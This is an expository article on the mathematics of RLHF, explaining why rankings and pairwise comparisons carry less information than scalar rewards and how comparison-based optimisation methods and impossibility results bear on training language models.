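# Why human rankings are harder to optimise than scalar rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback

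## Comparisons, scores and the RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its guide. The rule by which the system chooses what to do is its policy. In a game, the policy maps positions to moves and the reward may be the final score. For a language model, the policy is the model itself: for a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible output y, and each answer is a draw from that distribution. Since prompts vary and outputs are random, training aims at an average. If r(x, y) is the reward for giving output y to prompt x, the value of a policy is its expected reward,

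V(π) = E[r(x, y)],

where the average runs over the prompts and over the outputs that the policy produces for them. An optimal policy is one with the highest value.

All this assumes that somebody can write r down. A game comes with a score, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A simple formula based on the robot's sensors will often favour behaviour that raises the number without producing what the designer wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with human judgement. Usually, people see two or more outputs and pick the best one or rank them, without stating how good any of them is. This is called ranking-only (ordinal) feedback, whereas a number for how good an output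 is would be a scalar reward, or cardinal feedback.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual pipeline has three steps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) sets them out for summarising Reddit posts, starting from a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

1. People compare outputs. Paid labelers read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better summary. The researchers released about 65,000 such comparisons.
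2. The comparisons train a reward model. This second network takes a post and a summary and returns one number, and training adjusts it until the gaps between its numbers predict which summary people choose.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update.

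People take no part in the third step because a training run needs far more judgements than they could supply. The reward model provides those judgements instead. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward cut human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. In one of their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour to collect.

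In the third step the policy does not maximise the score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for departing from the starting model π₀, so that the quantity to maximise became

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ is the weight of this KL penalty. (RLHF papers mostly write β instead, but β has other uses in the literature on preferences.) The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. It also makes the size of the scores matter, because multiplying every reward by ten leads to the same policy as dividing λ by ten.

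Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to many kinds of instructions to produce InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement, and each ranking task covered four to nine outputs, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs are not independent, because four outputs can be ordered in only 24 ways, while six independent yes-or-no answers could come out in 64. Even so, labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

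Developers still collect comparisons. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches RLHF through the InstructGPT steps, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers. AI systems now also supply some of the judgements. Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not publicly known how developers of the latest models divide the work between people and machines.

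### What a comparison reports

To prove results about learning from comparisons, theorists model the human judge as an oracle. A comparison oracle takes two options and returns the better one. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, defined a more general ranking oracle, which takes m options and returns the best k in order. A single comparison is the case m = 2, k = 1. The labelers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) picked the best of four outputs, so m = 4 and k = 1. Each choice implies three pairwise comparisons, half the six implied by a full ranking.

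Most of the theory assumes that the judge attaches an unobserved number, the latent utility u, to each output and compares those numbers. An exact comparison always returns the option with the higher utility, however small the difference. People are not like this. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The answer is therefore better treated as random, with a probability that depends on the gap in utility:

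P(A ≻ B) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

Here A ≻ B means that the judge prefers A to B. The link function F rises with the gap and equals one half when the gap is zero. Exact comparisons are the limiting case in which F jumps from 0 to 1.

*First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes a gradual link, where the error rate depends on the gap between the two options, from a simpler kind of error, where the oracle is right with at least some fixed probability above one half regardless of the gap. If these simpler errors are independent, asking the same question many times and taking the majority answer gives a nearly exact comparison. Under a gradual link, the error rate also carries information about the gap, because a judge who wavers between two outputs probably sees little difference between them.

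The standard choice of F is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)) / τ)).

The temperature τ sets how random the judge's answers are. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1. At τ = 1, the judge prefers A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. At τ = 0.1, the probability is above 0.9999, so the comparison is practically exact. At τ = 10, it is 0.52, which is close to chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

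InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives a rough sense of the size of real utility gaps. If all labelers shared one utility, answered independently, and compared pairs with the same gap, this rate would mean that each picked the better output about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of around 1.6τ. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate, because real pairs differ in their gaps and real labelers differ in their tastes.

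The formula depends only on the ratio of the utility gap to τ. Adding a constant to every utility therefore changes no probability, and neither does doubling both the utilities and τ. Chen and colleagues likewise note that, for any gradual link, comparisons cannot separate the scale of the objective from the scale of the noise without knowledge of the link. RLHF papers usually set τ = 1 without comment, which makes the judge's inconsistency the unit of reward. A reward difference of 1 then means that the log odds of preferring the higher-reward output are 1.

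For rankings of several items the usual extension is the Plackett–Luce model, whose formula appears in *Reward Modeling LLM*. It builds the ranking from the top. The judge chooses a first item from the whole set, then a second from what remains, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(u/τ). For three items,

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = e^(u(A)/τ) / (e^(u(A)/τ) + e^(u(B)/τ) + e^(u(C)/τ)) × e^(u(B)/τ) / (e^(u(B)/τ) + e^(u(C)/τ)).

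With utilities 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the two factors are about 0.67 and 0.73, so the judge returns the true order a little less than half the time. For two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Optimisation researchers usually minimise a cost f, whereas RLHF maximises a reward. Chen et al. and Tang et al. both minimise, so their oracles rank the point with the lower value as better. Setting f = −u converts between the two conventions. In optimisation, x is also the thing to choose, such as a model's settings, whereas in RLHF it is the prompt. The algebra is harmless, but Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, objects to the thinking behind it. In his view, costs in engineering are measurable quantities, while human preferences are relational and unstable and may not amount to a single number.

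### What an order leaves out

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) starts from the observation that preferences can always be rebuilt from rewards, so they arguably contain less information. The reward scores cannot be recovered from a ranking, because many different sets of scores produce the same one. If each score u is replaced by g(u), where g is any increasing function, the order of the outputs and the answer to every exact comparison stay the same. A ranking is therefore compatible with an unlimited number of sets of scores.

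Whether this matters depends on what the scores are for. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with rewards of either 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 1 and 1.1. In both cases C beats B and B beats A, so even a judge who makes no mistakes would rank the outputs the same way. One way to answer is to always give B, and another is to toss a fair coin to choose between A and C.

| Rewards of A, B, C | Average reward of B for certain | Average reward of the coin flip | Better choice |
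|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 5 | Coin flip |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.55 | B for certain |

If A's reward is 0 and B's is 1, a coin flip between A and C is better than getting B for certain exactly when C's reward is above 2. The ranking shows only that C's reward is above 1, so it doesn't determine which choice is better.

The ambiguity does no harm if the task is only to find the best output for this one prompt. C is best under both sets of rewards, so a policy that can always give C gains nothing from a coin flip. The ambiguity does matter when comparing average performance across prompts. One model might give a middling answer to every prompt, while another gives excellent answers to half of them and poor answers to the rest. Choosing between these models poses the same problem as the coin flip, and RLHF faces it because it aims to maximise expected reward, which is an average.

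Economists had already met this problem. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices satisfy a few axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and the person chooses as if to maximise its expected value. These choices include choices between gambles, which determine the sizes of the utilities. A judge who chose between B for certain and the coin flip would reveal which row of the table is the true one. Labelers in RLHF usually compare one output with another, not a sure output with a lottery over outputs, so their answers don't provide this information.

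### Why people rank at all

Scores can carry more information than comparisons, but they are hard to calibrate. A 4 out of 5 has to mean the same thing from day to day, across topics and for every labeler on the project. Labelers can compare two answers without a common scale. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave consistent ones much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Tang and colleagues argue that exact scores require too much effort or expertise to be practical.

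Scores can also be harder for a reward model to learn from than comparisons, even though they carry more information in principle. In one version of their experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on the true total reward of each clip, so there was no human error. On simulated robot tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

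Developers often discard information about how strong a preference is, even when they have it. According to Lambert, they commonly train on rankings and keep ratings only as supplementary data. In some early work on language models, labelers marked on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to another, and the researchers then reduced each mark to a choice between the two before training the reward model.

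### Three separate difficulties

The statement that rankings are harder to optimise than scores can mean several things, and the answers differ.

In the coin-flip example, the data do not determine the optimum, and additional exact comparisons would never help because both sets of rewards produce identical answers to every question. Wang and colleagues prove that in reinforcement learning, too, the optimal policy can be impossible to identify from exact comparisons. The same can happen with noisy comparisons when the link function is unknown, even if there are only two candidates for it.

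When the data do determine the optimum, the query complexity is the number of questions needed to find it. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from the sample complexity, which counts the learner's interactions with its environment, because queries take up human time, while interactions with a simulated environment mostly take up computing. A method may need a great many interactions but few queries.

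A theorem may require that the judge's errors follow a known curve, that the judge applies the same utility from one question to the next, or that all judges share one utility. Some judges do not fit this framework at all. If a person reliably prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of latent utilities can reproduce those preferences, so a reward model has no hidden score to learn.

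## Optimising one fixed objective from exact comparisons

In the simplest case, the function is fixed and the judge never errs. Suppose that x is a list of d adjustable numbers, such as the settings of an image generator, and that f(x) measures how bad the result is. The goal is to find the x with the lowest f(x). The optimiser can try any values of x, but the judge reports only which of them are better. This is a problem in zeroth-order optimisation, or optimisation without derivatives. Most methods in that field assume that each trial returns the value f(x) itself.

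### Direction without length

Most optimisation methods rely on the gradient ∇f(x), a vector that points in the direction of steepest increase and whose length is the slope in that direction. Comparing f at two nearby points gives the sign of a slope. If f(x + hv) is greater than f(x) for a very small positive h, then f rises in direction v.

With enough of these signs, the optimiser can find the gradient's direction. Suppose that d = 2 and the gradient at x is (3, 5), which the optimiser doesn't know. Small moves along each axis show that both components are positive, and a move along (−1, 1) shows that the second is larger. In direction (1, −b) the slope is 3 − 5b, which is positive exactly when b is below 0.6. The optimiser tries b = 0.5 and finds a rise, then b = 0.75 and finds a fall, and by halving the interval each time it approaches 0.6, the ratio of the first component to the second.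 *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) uses a version of this procedure adapted from Chenyi Zhang and Tongyang Li. By the paper's formula, 1,486 comparisons are enough to find the direction of a gradient with 100 components to within 0.01. An optimiser with exact values needs about 101 evaluations, one at x and one along each axis, and also gets the gradient's length.

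Comparisons cannot determine the gradient's length, however many are made. Every test above would have the same result for a function whose gradient is (30, 50). More generally, f and 2f put every pair of points in the same order, although the gradient of 2f is twice as long.

Ordinary gradient descent needs the gradient's length to set its steps. It moves from x to x − η∇f(x), where η is a constant, so its steps shrink as the gradient shrinks near the minimum. With f(x) = x² and η = 1/4, an optimiser that starts at 8 goes to 4, then 2, then 1. An optimiser that knows only the gradient's direction and always takes steps of length 1 may never converge. If it starts at 8.5, it moves down to 0.5 and then alternates between −0.5 and 0.5.

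The same gap blocks the standard ways of speeding up gradient descent. Accelerated methods, which Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983, combine the current gradient with earlier ones. On smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, they reduce the error in proportion to 1/k² after k steps, compared with 1/k for plain gradient descent. But their steps also scale with the gradient's length, which comparisons don't reveal. A common alternative is to add a penalty for distance from the starting point, which makes the function more sharply curved, and then use a fast method designed for such functions. Richtárik and Mahran explain why this also fails. Suppose that moving from the start to a point y lowers f from 1 to 0 and adds a penalty of 2. The total rises from 1 to 2, so y is worse. If the true objective is 10f, the total falls from 10 to 2, so y is better. Comparisons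 come out the same for f and 10f, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. The KL penalty in RLHF has the same problem, since it adds a term of known size to a score of unknown scale.

### From a ranking to a step

Tang and colleagues designed ZO-RankSGD (zeroth-order rank-based stochastic gradient descent) for the ranking oracle that returns the best k of m points in order. Each round goes as follows.

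1. The algorithm draws m random vectors ξ₁, …, ξ_m, whose components are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. It forms the trial points x + hξᵢ, where h sets the size of the perturbations.
2. The judge names the best k trial points in order.
3. The algorithm converts the ranking into a directed graph. Each trial point is a node, and an arrow runs from i to j whenever the ranking implies that i is better than j.
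4. It averages over all the arrows and moves:

g = (1/|E|) Σ (ξⱼ − ξᵢ),  x_new = x − ηg,

where |E| is the number of arrows. Each difference ξⱼ − ξᵢ points from a better trial point towards a worse one, so the update goes the opposite way.

With a single comparison (m = 2, k = 1) the estimator reduces to

ĝ = sign[f(x + hξ₁) − f(x + hξ₂)] · (ξ₁ − ξ₂).

Any one ĝ is mostly random, because the two perturbations differ in all d directions and the comparison returns a single bit. On average, however, it points uphill. Suppose that f is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Tang and colleagues prove that

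⟨∇f(x), E[ĝ]⟩ ≥ ‖∇f(x)‖ − C_d hL,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and C_d is a constant that depends only on d. With the true gradient in place of ĝ, the left side would be ‖∇f(x)‖², the square of the length. Here the length appears only to the first power, because ĝ carries no information about it. As h shrinks, the average of ĝ approaches a vector of length 2/√π, about 1.13, on steep and gentle slopes alike.

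The expected change in f after one step then satisfies

E[f(x − ηĝ)] − f(x) ≤ −η‖∇f(x)‖ + ηC_d hL + η²Ld.

The first term on the right is the progress. The second is the progress lost to comparisons that curvature has reversed, and it shrinks with smaller perturbations. The third is the progress lost to overshooting and to moving in irrelevant directions, and it falls with the square of the step size. For any nonzero gradient, the sum is negative when h and η are small enough.

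Over T rounds, steps of η = 1/√(dT) and perturbations of h = √(d/T)/C_d balance the three terms and give

E[min ‖∇f(x_t)‖] = O(√(d/T)),

where the minimum runs over the rounds. Four times as many rounds therefore halve the bound, and twice as many settings require twice as many rounds. The theorem assumes exact rankings and a function that is twice continuously differentiable, is L-smooth and has a lower bound. It doesn't assume convexity, so it guarantees only a nearly flat point, which may be a local minimum or a saddle. It also guarantees only that some round reaches such a point, and an optimiser that cannot see gradient lengths has no direct way of telling which one.

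In practice, the judge can also choose the step size. Tang and colleagues add a line search in which the judge picks the best of the current point and several points at decreasing distances along −g. If the current point wins, the round brought no improvement.

### How much a longer ranking adds

Suppose the judge ranks the top 3 of 5 trial points. This fixes nine of the ten pairwise results: three among the ranked points and six between ranked and unranked points. Only the order of the two unranked points remains unknown. In general, ranking the top k of m points fixes km − k(k + 1)/2 results. Each perturbation's weight in the move is its number of wins minus its number of losses, divided by nine in this example.

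| Trial point | Wins | Losses | Weight in the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | +4/9 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | +2/9 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each unranked point | 0 | 3 | −3/9 |

The optimiser moves towards the first two points and away from the unranked ones, while the third drops out.

A ranking gives a less noisy update than a single comparison. When the perturbations are small, the ranking depends only on their components along the gradient. The update also includes their components in the other d − 1 directions, which add only noise. After a single comparison, the noise in each of these directions has a variance of 2. After the top-3-of-5 ranking, the variance is the sum of the squared weights, 38/81, or about 0.47. Nine independent comparisons would reduce it to 2/9, or about 0.22. The nine results from one ranking reduce it only as much as four or five independent comparisons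 would, because each trial point appears in several pairs.

This overlap also limits what the optimiser gains from showing the judge more points. In the analysis by Tang and colleagues, the noise has one part of order d/(km), which vanishes as m grows, and another of order d/k, which does not. If the judge picks only the best of m points, the winner gets a weight of 1 however large m is, so its irrelevant components are kept in full. Only a longer ranked list averages them out. In tests on two standard functions, a full ranking of 10 points worked better than picking the best of 100.

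### Experiments with rankings in place of scores

Those two functions, a simple quadratic bowl and the curved Rosenbrock valley, each had 100 variables. Every method could query 15 points per round, and the gradient-based ones used five of these for a line search. Averaged over ten runs, ZO-RankSGD did about as well as ZO-SGD, a similar algorithm that receives exact values. It did better than both SCOBO, which learns from pairwise comparisons, and CMA-ES, a widely used heuristic that relies on rankings. The pattern was the same with 10,000 variables, though CMA-ES was left out because its 10,000 × 10,000 matrix took too long to update.

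The second experiment trained linear policies with 18, 24 and 108 parameters to control three simulated robots. The oracle ranked five complete runs at a time by their true total reward. ZO-RankSGD clearly beat CMA-ES on all three tasks and again performed about as well as the method that used the rewards directly. Tang and colleagues also predicted that a full ranking of five runs, which gives ten overlapping pairwise results, would be more useful than four independent comparisons and less useful than ten, and the results were consistent with this. By the variance calculation above, such a ranking is equivalent to five independent comparisons.

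People supplied the rankings only in the third experiment. It used Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a text prompt and a block of random noise into an image. The algorithm kept the model fixed and adjusted the 576 numbers that made up the noise. A user saw six images per round and either ranked the best ones or, during a line search, picked a favourite. After 10 to 20 rounds, the fingers and eyes in one picture looked more accurate, and another picture included the orange juice specified in its prompt. The researchers also ran 50 rounds of optimisation using scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text, and some of those images turned out worse than the originals. This experiment provides the weakest evidence of the three because the researchers ranked the images themselves, used no independent raters and present only a selection of examples. However, it fits the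 theory's setting unusually well, with one judge, one image and a small number of adjustable values.

### Counting the questions

For convex functions, theorists can bound the error f(x) − f* itself, where f* is the lowest possible value, and count the queries needed to bring it below a target ε. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) does this for strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. Its motivating examples include fitting glasses or a hearing aid, where the patient repeatedly says whether a new setting is better or worse. If each answer is right with a fixed probability above one half, the paper's algorithm needs about d·log²(1/ε) comparisons, ignoring smaller factors, and any algorithm needs at least about d·log(1/ε). Both counts grow slowly as ε shrinks, so each additional digit of accuracy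 takes relatively few extra comparisons.

Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities … on Smooth Functions*, provided explicit counts for an algorithm that ranks many points at once. It perturbs the current point at random, moves towards the best quarter of the trial points and away from the worst quarter, and ignores the middle half. If f is L-smooth and its curvature is at least μ, the count is of order

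(dL/μ) · log(dL/(μδ)) · log(1/ε),

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Methods that see exact values need about (dL/μ)·log(1/ε), so the ranking costs one additional logarithmic factor. For functions that are only smooth, the paper's introduction gives (dL/ε)·log(1/ε), although its abstract has a different expression. The proof contains a slip. It treats the top quarter of a sample of standard normal variables as if they all exceeded 2, when the usual cut-off is about 0.67. A smaller constant should repair the argument without changing the form of the result.

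Many convex functions have flat regions and are not strongly convex. For these, the natural measure of difficulty is the relative accuracy A = LR²/ε, where R bounds the distance from the starting point to a minimum. Because the function is smooth, the initial error is at most LR²/2, so A = 10,000 means reducing the largest possible initial error by a factor of 5,000. In 2024 Zhang and Li found two comparison methods for this class, one based on descent with steps of controlled length and one that repeatedly cuts away part of the search region. They left open whether comparisons also allow acceleration. In November 2026 Richtárik and Mahran showed that they do, with a method that needs about d√A comparisons. The last column below ignores constants and logarithms.

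| Method | Feedback | Order of queries | d = 1,000, A = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent (Zhang and Li) | Comparisons | dA | 10,000,000 |
| Cutting planes (Zhang and Li) | Comparisons | d² | 1,000,000 |
| Accelerated (Richtárik and Mahran) | Comparisons | d√A | 100,000 |
| Accelerated, gradients from finite differences | Exact values | d√A | 100,000 |

For A between 32 and d², no comparison method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Any comparison can be computed from the exact values at its two points, so a comparison method needs at least half as many queries as the best method with exact values, which needs about d√A. Above d², cutting planes work better and are again close to optimal. According to Richtárik and Mahran, an automated research system called LongTails produced a comparison method with nearly the same bound at about the same time.

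The orders describe how the number of comparisons grows, but they omit large constant factors. For the example in the table, the paper's formula gives a maximum of about 200 million comparisons. Most of these are for searches that must be extremely precise.

Even with exact values, optimisation can require many queries. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) considers convex functions that may have sharp corners. At an accuracy of order 1/√d, deterministic methods need about d² exact values, up to logarithmic factors, while methods that also receive a slope at each point need only about d queries. In that problem, the large increase in queries comes from lacking slopes, and it occurs even before rankings replace the exact values.

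### Acceleration without gradient length

The accelerated method of Richtárik and Mahran replaces each step that would need the gradient's length with a search for the lowest point along a line or in a plane. Rescaling f doesn't move these points. In an idealised version, let n_k be the gradient at the current point x_k, shrunk or stretched to length 1. Each round has three steps:

1. Add n_k to a memory vector s, the sum of all the unit gradients so far.
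2. Search along the ray from x_k in the direction −n_k for its lowest point p.
3. Search the plane that contains the starting point x₀, the point p and the direction s, and take its lowest point as x_(k+1).

The ray search makes up for not knowing the gradient's length, G_k. An ordinary gradient step would have length G_k/L, which the optimiser cannot calculate. But that step would end somewhere on the ray, and f is at least as low at the ray's lowest point. The error Δ_k = f(x_k) − f* therefore falls by at least G_k²/(2L), the decrease that the ordinary step guarantees.

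The plane search produces the acceleration. At the lowest point of a plane, the gradient is perpendicular to the plane, so each new unit gradient is at right angles to the sum of the earlier ones. By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of K unit gradients then has length √K, whereas K arrows in the same direction would add up to length K. Convexity gives Δ_k/G_k ≤ ⟨n_k, x₀ − x*⟩, where x* is a minimum, and adding this up over K rounds gives

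Σ Δ_k/G_k ≤ R√K.

The ray search provides a bound from the other side. Long gradients would have brought the error down quickly, so if the error is still large after K rounds, the gradients must have been short and the ratios Δ_k/G_k large. In exact terms, their sum is at least K^(3/2) · √(Δ_K/(2L)). Combining the two bounds gives

Δ_K ≤ 2LR²/K²,

which is the accelerated rate. About √(2A) rounds are enough.

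A comparison oracle can carry out every part of this method approximately. The sign tests described earlier estimate n_k, bisection searches the ray, and a two-dimensional cutting method searches the plane. The errors raise the number of rounds about sevenfold, to 10√A, and each round takes about d comparisons times a logarithmic factor. Unlike the idealised version, this one requires L and R in advance. At A = 100, the plane search must come within about 5 × 10⁻²³ LR² of the lowest value. Ordinary computer arithmetic may not resolve differences this small, and human judges certainly could not.

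If the objective is smooth and convex and the judge makes no errors, using rankings instead of exact scores makes optimisation only a little harder. Comparisons never reveal the gradient's magnitude, but the optimiser can reach the minimum without it, and the number of queries grows almost as slowly as with exact scores.

### Judges who make mistakes

This conclusion survives errors if every answer is right with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, whatever the earlier answers were. The remedy is again a majority vote, here over r repetitions of each question. If the whole run involves N comparisons and the chance of any wrong majority is to stay below δ, it is enough that

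r ≥ log(N/δ) / (2(p − 1/2)²).

For 100,000 comparisons and a 1% risk of failure, this means 51 repetitions at p = 0.9, 129 at p = 0.75 and more than 3,200 at p = 0.55. The number of repetitions depends on accuracy only through the logarithm, so Richtárik and Mahran's method keeps the accelerated rate. In the same error model, an earlier method by Saha, Koren and Mansour needed a number of comparisons proportional to A instead of √A.

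Majority voting fails if the judge makes the same mistake every time, because asking again adds no information. The guarantee also fails if the judge's accuracy approaches one half on close comparisons, because no single p above one half then holds for every question.

### Many parameters and random outcomes

Because of the factor d, applying these methods directly to a language model would take a very large number of rounds. Stable Diffusion's noise had 576 numbers, whereas the smaller InstructGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters. The bound √(d/T) is of little use until the number of rounds exceeds the number of parameters. Exact scores wouldn't remove this factor, since zeroth-order methods that use them depend on d in much the same way. RLHF avoids the problem because the formula for the policy's output probabilities is known, so a computer can calculate how each parameter affects them,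 and people only have to judge outputs.

A more basic limitation is that every theorem so far assumes a judge who compares f at two points. In RLHF, the points would be two policies and f would be negative expected reward, but labelers compare individual outputs. As the coin-flip example showed, a ranking of outputs may not determine which policy has the higher average reward.

In the second paper of December 2025, *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities … on Stochastic Smooth Functions*, Ye concludes that order alone is enough to match the best methods that use values. This would close the gap, but a key step in the proof uses information that a ranking cannot supply. The objective is an average over random draws. In each round, the oracle ranks all the trial points under the same draw, as if a labeler compared several policies on one prompt with all other randomness held fixed.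 The proof then multiplies the step size by the length of the gradient for that draw, which gives the draw its proper weight in the average. A ranking does not reveal this length. Without it, a prompt on which the policies barely differ can move the parameters as far as one on which they differ greatly.

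## Why an order is not enough when the objective is an average

Most changes to a policy help on some prompts and hurt on others, and their effect on expected reward depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. Exact comparisons show only which answers got better and which got worse. Suppose a change raises the reward on 60 of 100 prompts by 0.1 each and lowers it on the other 40 by 1 each. The new policy wins 60% of the comparisons, but its average reward is 0.34 lower.

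### Identical comparisons, opposite gradients

Chen and colleagues reduce the problem to choosing a number z that minimises the average of two functions. Each comparison uses one of the functions, picked with equal probability, and shows which of two values of z makes that function lower. The paper considers two versions of this problem.

| | First function | Second function | Average | Best move |
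|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3z | −z | z | Lower z |
| Version 2 | z | −3z | −z | Raise z |

In both versions, the first function rises with z and the second falls, so every exact comparison gives the same result in one version as in the other. An optimiser therefore cannot distinguish the versions, and any direction it chooses is wrong in one of them. If it chooses at random, its probabilities of error in the two versions add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. Any gradient estimate also has a mean squared error of at least 1 in one of the versions, which is no better than always estimating zero.

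The two functions can stand for two equally common prompts, with z as a setting of the language model. In version 1, raising z by 1 makes the answer to the first prompt worse by 3 and the answer to the second better by 1. In version 2, the same change makes the first answer worse by 1 and the second better by 3. In both versions, a labeler who compares answers one prompt at a time reports that the first answer got worse and the second got better. Chen and colleagues credit the idea to Saha and colleagues, who used it to show that comparisons may not identify the minimum of an average.

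When the objective is an average over several prompts, comparisons still reveal the direction of each prompt's gradient. The gradient of the average is a weighted sum of these directions, and the weights include the gradients' unknown lengths. The lengths are not needed while a single step can improve every prompt. For example, if one prompt's loss rises fastest in direction (1, 0) and another's in direction (0, 1), a small step along (−1, −1) lowers both, whatever the lengths are. Training can continue like this until every step that helps one prompt hurts another. After that, even exact comparisons cannot show which direction improves the average.

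### Outcomes that the policy cannot choose

In the earlier coin-flip example, the policy could avoid the dilemma by always giving the best output. C. Wang and colleagues prove their impossibility result, Lemma 3, with an example in which no action guarantees the best state. Of the two possible actions, b always leads to state s₂, while a leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability. The judge always prefers s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃ and s₁ to s₃. Two sets of rewards fit these answers.

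| Rewards of s₁, s₂, s₃ | Average reward of a | Average reward of b | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.25 | 0 | b |
| 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | a |

Knowing all the probabilities is not enough to determine the optimal action. Choosing between a and b at random is not optimal under either set of rewards, but it would limit the expected loss to 0.125 in both cases.

In the framework of Wang and colleagues, the judge sees only completed trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the system has produced, so it cannot compare the two actions as gambles. Action a leads to s₁ half the time and to s₃ the other half, so it wins exactly half its comparisons with b under both sets of rewards.

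### Trade-offs between prompts

A chatbot's answer usually involves no lottery, since the labeler judges the text itself. But the same model has to answer many prompts, and training that improves some answers can make others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that these tradeoffs alone are enough to make the best model unidentifiable. By its Theorem 4.1, no algorithm that receives only comparisons of responses to the same prompt, however many, can select the best available model for every set of available models and every preference a developer might have.

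The proof needs two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better response to prompt x₁ and the second gives the better response to x₂. One developer cares more about x₁ and another cares more about x₂, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their comparison data are therefore identical, so the algorithm returns the same model for both, and one of them gets the model that is worse for them. In the paper's illustration, model A avoids a dangerous medical error, a benefit worth 100 units, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, a benefit of 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is better by 99.6 units in total.

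The theorem doesn't depend on disagreement between people, because there is only one developer whose preference counts. Whitfill and Slocum assume that this preference ranks whole models and satisfies axioms like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They then show that the developer must rank models by a sum of rewards over prompts and responses, weighted by the probability of each response. The same ranking of models results if each reward r(x, y) is replaced by

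a · r(x, y) + b(x),

where a is any positive number and b(x) is any constant for prompt x. The constants have no effect because a model cannot choose which prompts it receives. The multiplier a, however, must be the same for every prompt. Exact comparisons within each prompt would still come out the same if every prompt had its own multiplier, and those multipliers decide how much a gain on one prompt is worth in losses on another.

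### Routing prompts to capabilities

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how large the loss can be. Post-training, which includes RLHF, follows a language model's initial training on text. In their simplified account, a model enters this stage with m fixed capabilities, such as solving a problem directly or checking each step, and post-training only changes which one it applies to each prompt. They cite evidence that base models already show reasoning behaviours, and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

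The model first sorts each prompt into one of a limited number of internal categories. It then applies one capability, or a random mixture of several, to every prompt in that category. Post-training can change both steps, but there are far more prompts than categories, so the model has to treat many different prompts alike. An ideal judge correctly names the capability with the better result for every prompt and every pair of capabilities.

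Suppose there is only one category, which contains three prompts. The utilities below are illustrative, but they have the same structure as an example in the paper.

| Capability | Rank on the three prompts | Utilities, case 1 | Total | Utilities, case 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st, 1st, 3rd | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| B | 3rd, 3rd, 1st | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| C | 2nd, 2nd, 2nd | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 |

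Capability C never comes first, but it is the best choice in case 1 because it is nearly as good as the winner on every prompt. Zhao and colleagues call such an option a compromise candidate. Standard RLHF would choose A in both cases. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model and maximising its score without a KL penalty selects the Borda winner, the option with the most head-to-head wins. Here A has four wins, C three and B two.

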